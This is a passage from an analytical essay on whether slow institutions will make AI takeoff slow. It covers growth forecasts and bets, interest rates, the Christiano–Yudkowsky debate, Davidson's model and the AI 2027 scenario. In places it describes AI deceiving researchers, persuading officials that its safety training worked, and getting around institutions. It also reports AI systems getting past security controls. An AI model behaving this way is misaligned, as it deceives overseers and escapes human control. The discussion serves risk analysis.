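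The survey also has more ordinary weaknesses. Only about 3 percent of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the especially well-known group. The researchers showed respondents charts of past growth, which may have pulled forecasts towards the historical rate. They offered prizes for good explanations rather than for accuracy.

The wording of the scenario question is another concern. Respondents had to predict which scenario a panel of experts would later choose, which isn't quite the same as saying which one they expect themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*'s description of a similar question after readers pointed out this difference.

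### A bet on 15 percent growth

A bet gives people a stronger reason to state what they really think. In August 2026 Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill that US growth would stay below 15 percent. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the terms. The fast-growth side wins if real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached as of a year earlier. A recovery from a recession doesn't count, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth.

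The fast-growth side stands to lose $60,000 and the slow-growth side $240,000. At these four-to-one odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, but the people betting need not believe that figure. If Moll thinks the chance is 5 percent, he would expect to gain $7,500 from his own bet of $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000. MacAskill's side presumably puts the chance above 20 percent, perhaps well above, since money would be worth less to them if everyone had become much richer.

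If the fast-growth side wins, it will be very hard to argue that slow procedures must hold growth to a few percent. But one quarter of fast growth is enough to win, so a one-off jump while AI takes over office work would count even if growth then fell back.

A win for Moll would settle much less. He would still win the bet if income per person grew by 12 percent a year from 2028 to 2033, even though the average American would be almost twice as rich and he and Imas would have been wrong about double-digit growth. He would also win if AI progress stalled, if a recession hid AI's effects, or if growth did not explode until 2034.

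Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes an older bet that allows more time but requires faster growth. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. Barnett also wins if world energy consumption rises that much above its own previous peak, so he could win if there were an industrial boom that didn't show up in GDP statistics.

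### What interest rates can show

Financial markets involve far more money than these bets. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, which pushes up interest rates. Expecting AI to cause a catastrophe would also discourage saving, so rates should rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. A standard formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

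*r* ≈ *ρ* + *θ* × *g*

where *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption and *θ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1 percent and *θ* is 1, growth of 2 percent a year implies a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 10 percent implies 11 percent. Ten-year US government bonds with protection against inflation paid only about 2 percent above inflation in 2025. Investors as a group were evidently not counting on a boom within ten years.

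Interest rates are much less useful for detecting a small chance of a boom. Suppose investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will jump from 2 to 10 percent a year after five years. Average expected growth over ten years rises by only 0.4 percentage points, and a ten-year interest rate rises by about as much under this formula. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move rates that much.

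The formula also assumes that the people who save expect to share in the growth. If most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies, everyone else might save more in case they lost their jobs, which would hold rates down. Even if low rates mean investors expect slow growth, the rates don't show whether investors doubt the technology or expect slow institutions to hold it back.

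## Does a slow economy mean a slow takeoff?

Slow growth could mean that people will have plenty of time to adapt to AI, or only that the economy is a poor gauge of how fast AI is improving. The best-known definition of a slow takeoff treats the economy as a good gauge. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed it in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, where he defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year.

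World output must grow 19 percent a year to double in four years, and 100 percent to double in one. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is therefore a larger boom than any in history. He would call it a fast takeoff if world output kept growing by about 3 percent a year until superintelligent AI arrived and then doubled within a year.

### Why Christiano expects an economic warning

Christiano reasons that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed online what this means for AI research. Christiano expects that AI will at some point double the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He thinks that when AI first contributes as much as people do, its contribution will still take about a year to double, rather than weeks,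 so people would see the change coming.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, researchers could test AI systems slightly below human level and governments would have time to respond. In a fast takeoff, researchers would have to solve the safety problems beforehand, without trial and error. Christiano, who argues for a slow takeoff, put the chance of a fast one at about one third.

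World output has mostly behaved as he expects. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. In the data that Tom Davidson uses in his *Takeoff speeds report*, no doubling since 1100 came more than 2.7 times as fast as the one before. Going straight from today's doubling time of roughly 20 years to one year would be a 20-fold speedup. But estimates of ancient output are little more than guesses, and no earlier technology could take over research.

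### Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt end

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has two separate reasons for expecting world output to stay on its trend until AI suddenly kills everyone.

One disagreement is about whether a small improvement in AI technology could make an enormous difference to what it does. Yudkowsky compares AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average but keeps growing if it releases 1.001. He also points to human evolution, in which a modest change from a chimpanzee-like brain eventually led to nuclear power plants. Astral Codex Ten notes that if the roughly 500 million years of animal evolution were scaled down to the length of AI research since 1955, the last seven million years would take up only about one year. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting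 chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies will try to make every AI system as useful as they can.

Yudkowsky's other reason is close to Cowen's argument. In 2021 he pointed out that scientists could design a vaccine in a day but needed years to get permission to sell it. He said that regulation also accounts for most of the cost of aircraft, and that building houses is largely illegal. He argued that an AI that improved the designs of these products would therefore add little to GDP. Only an AI capable enough to get around the institutions would have a large effect, and he thought such an AI could end the world. Cowen and Yudkowsky agree that institutions block most uses of AI, but only Cowen concludes that takeoff will be slow.

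Christiano answered that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some places might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

Christiano conceded more about AI research. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper came to set its pace, and Christiano said that he would then have been wrong. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and one day became willing. A procedural delay can therefore make the eventual change more abrupt. Suppose the speed-up that AI could provide doubles every year, but a rule prevents researchers from using it for five years. When the rule ends, research becomes 32 times as fast at once rather than gradually.

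Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed betting on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. Christiano considered this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve and wanted to exclude recovery from a pandemic. They didn't settle the terms that night, and Yudkowsky could hardly have collected if he had won, because he would have won only if a catastrophe came first. World output has not come close to 10 percent growth in any year since.

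Driverless cars provide mixed evidence. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that the company that ends the world could use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it. Regulators have let Waymo carry passengers in several cities, so they don't block everything. But reaching this point took more than 20 years from the first successful desert races between driverless cars, and California has barred Waymo from its freeways again.

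### Kokotajlo's point of no return

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, rejected economic output as a measure of either. He argued that people who worry about AI risk should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce that risk. He expected this point to come well before any visible catastrophe, perhaps when a company deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it.

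Faster growth and a point of no return would both result from new AI abilities, but they might require different abilities and follow them after different delays. Suppose AI that can automate many jobs appears in 2028 and takes five years to spread through the economy, while AI that can gain decisive political influence appears in 2030 and takes only one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2031, two years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful AI came first.

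Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI might gain influence before it speeds up economic growth. An AI that costs $1 million a day to run is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction could afford one as an adviser. A hostile AI might not need an army at first if it could persuade officials that its safety training had worked and that the critics were paranoid, which some respected people would be saying anyway. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market, so that it shifted power without raising output.

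Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't pick up until around 1850. The example shows that power can change hands on a huge scale without a visible change in world output growth. It is weaker evidence about how fast this can happen, because the conquests took centuries. Kokotajlo also warns against relying on it heavily.

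He suggests defining a slow takeoff by five conditions in the period before the first possible point of no return:

- smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn
- the important AI systems differ from one another
- many people are worried about the risks
- several projects are at the frontier, not just one or two
- new technologies have already made the world strange

These conditions are closer to what Christiano wanted from a slow takeoff than output is, but they are much harder to measure, so people could easily disagree about whether the world had met them. Kokotajlo also accepts that growth may accelerate first. His argument shows that low growth is not reliable evidence of safety, but it provides much less evidence about whether a catastrophe is likely.

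Procedural bottlenecks prevented the economic boom that Christiano relied on as a warning, but people noticed some of the other warnings he had in mind. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused some of its most advanced work after its AI systems got past security controls. Voters backed restrictions on data centres in nearly every local ballot that November.

### Why harms can arrive before benefits

In his 2026 essay, Charles Jones argues that weak links slow down AI's benefits and "may actually speed up the risks". An economy gains fully from AI only when AI has improved almost every essential task, but an attacker may need to damage only one of those tasks.

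Suppose a product requires 20 steps, and the slowest step determines how much a company can make. The company must double the capacity of all 20 steps to double its output, but an attacker can stop production by breaking just one. If AI learned to handle one more step each year, the company would wait 20 years to double its output, but the first dangerous ability might appear in the first year. Future Economist, a newsletter that reported on a Berkeley lecture by Jones, calls this difference in timing another reason for the AI safety investments he advocates.

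His example in a May 2026 talk was Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic restricted access in April to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

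Slow procedures can make such an ability more dangerous. If a hospital can test and install 50 software fixes a month and AI reveals 200 flaws a month, the number of unfixed flaws grows by 150 a month. The hospital has good reason to test every fix, since a faulty one could shut down its equipment, but attackers can exploit the unfixed flaws without waiting for anyone's approval.

Attacks also have weak links. Someone who wants to release a dangerous virus has to obtain materials, grow the virus and spread it, and can fail at any of these steps. Procedures such as checking who orders genetic material would delay the harm. Jones's argument is therefore stronger for attacks on software, which involve few physical steps, than for biological weapons, though he worries about both.

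Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, summarising a presentation of Jones and Tonetti's work with the same growth model, suggests that explosive growth may be delayed by 75 years and that humanity may therefore have time to deal with inequality, political problems and AI's existential risks. This follows only if the dangers depend on how far AI has spread through the economy. Slower growth gives no extra time to prepare for an AI that can already attack the financial system.

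Jones bases his estimate of what prevention is worth on the $10 million that US policy analysis typically places on saving one life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per head. If AI poses such a risk over two decades, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it would be justified. Jones acknowledges that this calculation leaves out how well the spending would work. He considers it easy to justify at least $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of US GDP.

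### Delays in Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model was the most detailed early attempt to estimate the speed of takeoff. It measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. The best guess in Open Philanthropy's summary is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 percent of them, though the factor could be anywhere from 10 to 100 million.

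If rising investment alone increased effective compute about 3.2-fold a year, crossing that gap would take eight years. Davidson's best guess falls to five years when he includes AI's help with research and with earning money for larger training runs. The median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is about three years. Davidson made these estimates when AI could do much less, and the median simulation didn't reach full automation of cognitive work until 2043.

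The model barely accounts for slow human steps. It counts a task as one that AI can "readily" do if companies could profitably adapt their work to AI within a year, and then assumes no further delay before they use it. Davidson lengthened his estimates by roughly 30 percent to allow for such obstacles, but also gave more weight to the possibility of a sudden jump in AI's abilities. His final median estimate stayed at three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than four months and a 10 percent chance of more than 20 years. He expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, because these activities face fewer regulations and don't depend on public acceptance.

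The simulations also produce growth rates for world output, which Davidson considers too high because they leave out delays. These rates can be used to estimate how much warning a delay would remove. In the median results, output doubles every 21.1 years when AI is ten years away from being able to do all cognitive tasks, every 8.4 years when it is five years away, every 2.4 years when it is two years away and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. If output lagged four years behind AI's abilities, it would be doubling every 8.4 years instead of every 0.7 years when AI was one year away.

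| How far output lags behind AI's abilities | World growth one year before AI can do all cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| No lag | 169% a year |
| 1 year | 33% |
| 4 years | 8.6% |
| 9 years | 3.3% |

With a nine-year lag, growth would look almost normal a year before AI could do every cognitive task. This calculation is rough, because a long lag would also reduce the revenue companies have to buy chips, which would delay full automation somewhat. But AI companies can raise money from investors long before the economy benefits, so full automation would probably be delayed less than output.

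Davidson similarly thinks that the time between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output and AI being able to kill everyone could be many years shorter than his model predicts. The dangerous AI could even come first.

### AI 2027 and its successor

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much faster takeoff, almost all of it inside one company. In March 2027 the fictional company has AI workers equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed. They make its research on algorithms only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and each extra programmer adds less than the last. By September AI makes this research about 50 times as fast, and superintelligent AI arrives around the end of the year.

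Human procedures matter at two points in the scenario. In the autumn of 2027, researchers find signs that the AI is deceiving them, and a small committee decides whether to slow down. The scenario has a different ending for each choice. Later, governments create special economic zones where robots can build factories without the usual permits. So the one human decision that might prevent disaster is made inside the company and the government, before the slow procedures in the rest of the economy, which come after superintelligence.

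A follow-up model from December 2025 put the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model had, mainly because it predicted that AI would speed up research less before that point. It includes computing power for experiments and skill at choosing good ones, but not automation in the wider economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts earlier again in the spring of 2026.

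Longer delays would affect these forecasts in different ways:

| Forecast | Longer delays in the rest of the economy | Longer delays inside AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model (2023) | Output rises later, and lower revenue slows AI somewhat | Takeoff takes longer |
| *AI 2027* (April 2025) | Robots and factories spread later, after superintelligence | Superintelligence comes later, and people have more time to notice deception |
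| The authors' next model (December 2025) | Little change unless computing power grows more slowly | Each stage of research automation comes later |

In all three, slow permits for data centres and power plants would delay AI itself by limiting computing power, while slow drug approvals or prescribing rules would affect only how soon people benefit.

So far, the pace of research is not far from that in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI makes algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR estimates the rate of progress in Anthropic's models in autumn 2026 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is between those two figures. The measures differ, though, because METR's covers all progress in the models, and METR attributes only part of the speed-up to AI.

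### What GDP leaves out

Even without any delays, GDP could miss much of a takeoff. National accounts generally value the research a company does for its own use at what the research costs. If an AI company spends $10 billion on research and its agents make ten times as many discoveries as before, GDP still includes only $10 billion. The discoveries show up later, once the company sells something based on them.

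Competition can also keep the measured value low. Yudkowsky pointed out that when several companies sell similar coding tools, they may earn much less than the tools are worth to users. Part of the remaining value is counted in GDP through the users' own products, but GDP excludes most of what people gain from using a free service at home.

Physical limits also keep economic output from growing in step with AI's abilities. In Davidson's model, if the amount of machinery and buildings stays fixed, even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise GDP only four- to sixfold. Going from 100 billion AI workers to a trillion might therefore fall far short of doubling GDP, but it could matter a great deal for military planning or hacking.

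Health is probably the largest benefit that GDP leaves out. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that gains in health may matter more for human well-being than AI's effect on growth. By the measure Jones uses for catastrophes, a treatment that lowered a person's risk of death by one percentage point would be worth $100,000, but GDP would include only what the patient or insurer paid for it. Even with modest growth, the world could therefore improve enormously if AI found cures for common diseases and regulators approved them.

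### Four combinations of capabilities and output

AI capabilities and economic output can grow at different speeds, so there are four possible combinations of fast and slow growth. In the table, capability growth is fast if AI goes from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them within about five years, and output growth is fast if it is at least 10 percent a year during that time.

| Capabilities | Output | What people would observe |
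|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | AI takes over most office work, and companies earn enough from it to pay for a rapid expansion of factories and power plants |
| Fast | Slow | AI does years of research in months, while approvals, profits and GDP change little |
| Slow | Fast | Progress in AI levels off, but companies quickly reorganise around the AI they already have, and growth jumps before fading |
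| Slow | Slow | Progress in AI levels off, and the technology spreads over decades, as electricity did |

The evidence as of late 2026 best fits fast growth in capabilities and slow growth in output. In November 2026 AI helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling more than twice a year. Yet most companies in McKinsey's survey report no effect from AI on operating profit, and most forecasters expect US growth to rise only slightly this decade. Of the possibilities in the table, levelling off fits this evidence least, although progress is not guaranteed to continue.

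The same evidence also fits the early stage of a takeoff in which output later speeds up too. Christiano's definition can't yet distinguish between the two, because even if world output began to grow by 19 percent a year in January 2027, it wouldn't complete a four-year doubling until the end of 2030. If output doubled within a single year before then, takeoff would be fast by his definition, however much warning people had received from other sources.

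Davidson's simulations show why current economic growth is weak evidence of when AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, roughly the model's rate ten years before that point. Either that point is about a decade away and output is keeping up with AI, or it is much closer and output is lagging. GDP would look the same in both cases, so what AI can do is better evidence, especially inside the companies that build it. If AI takes over most research tasks at those companies by 2028 while the world economy still grows by 3 percent, a long lag will be the more likely explanation.
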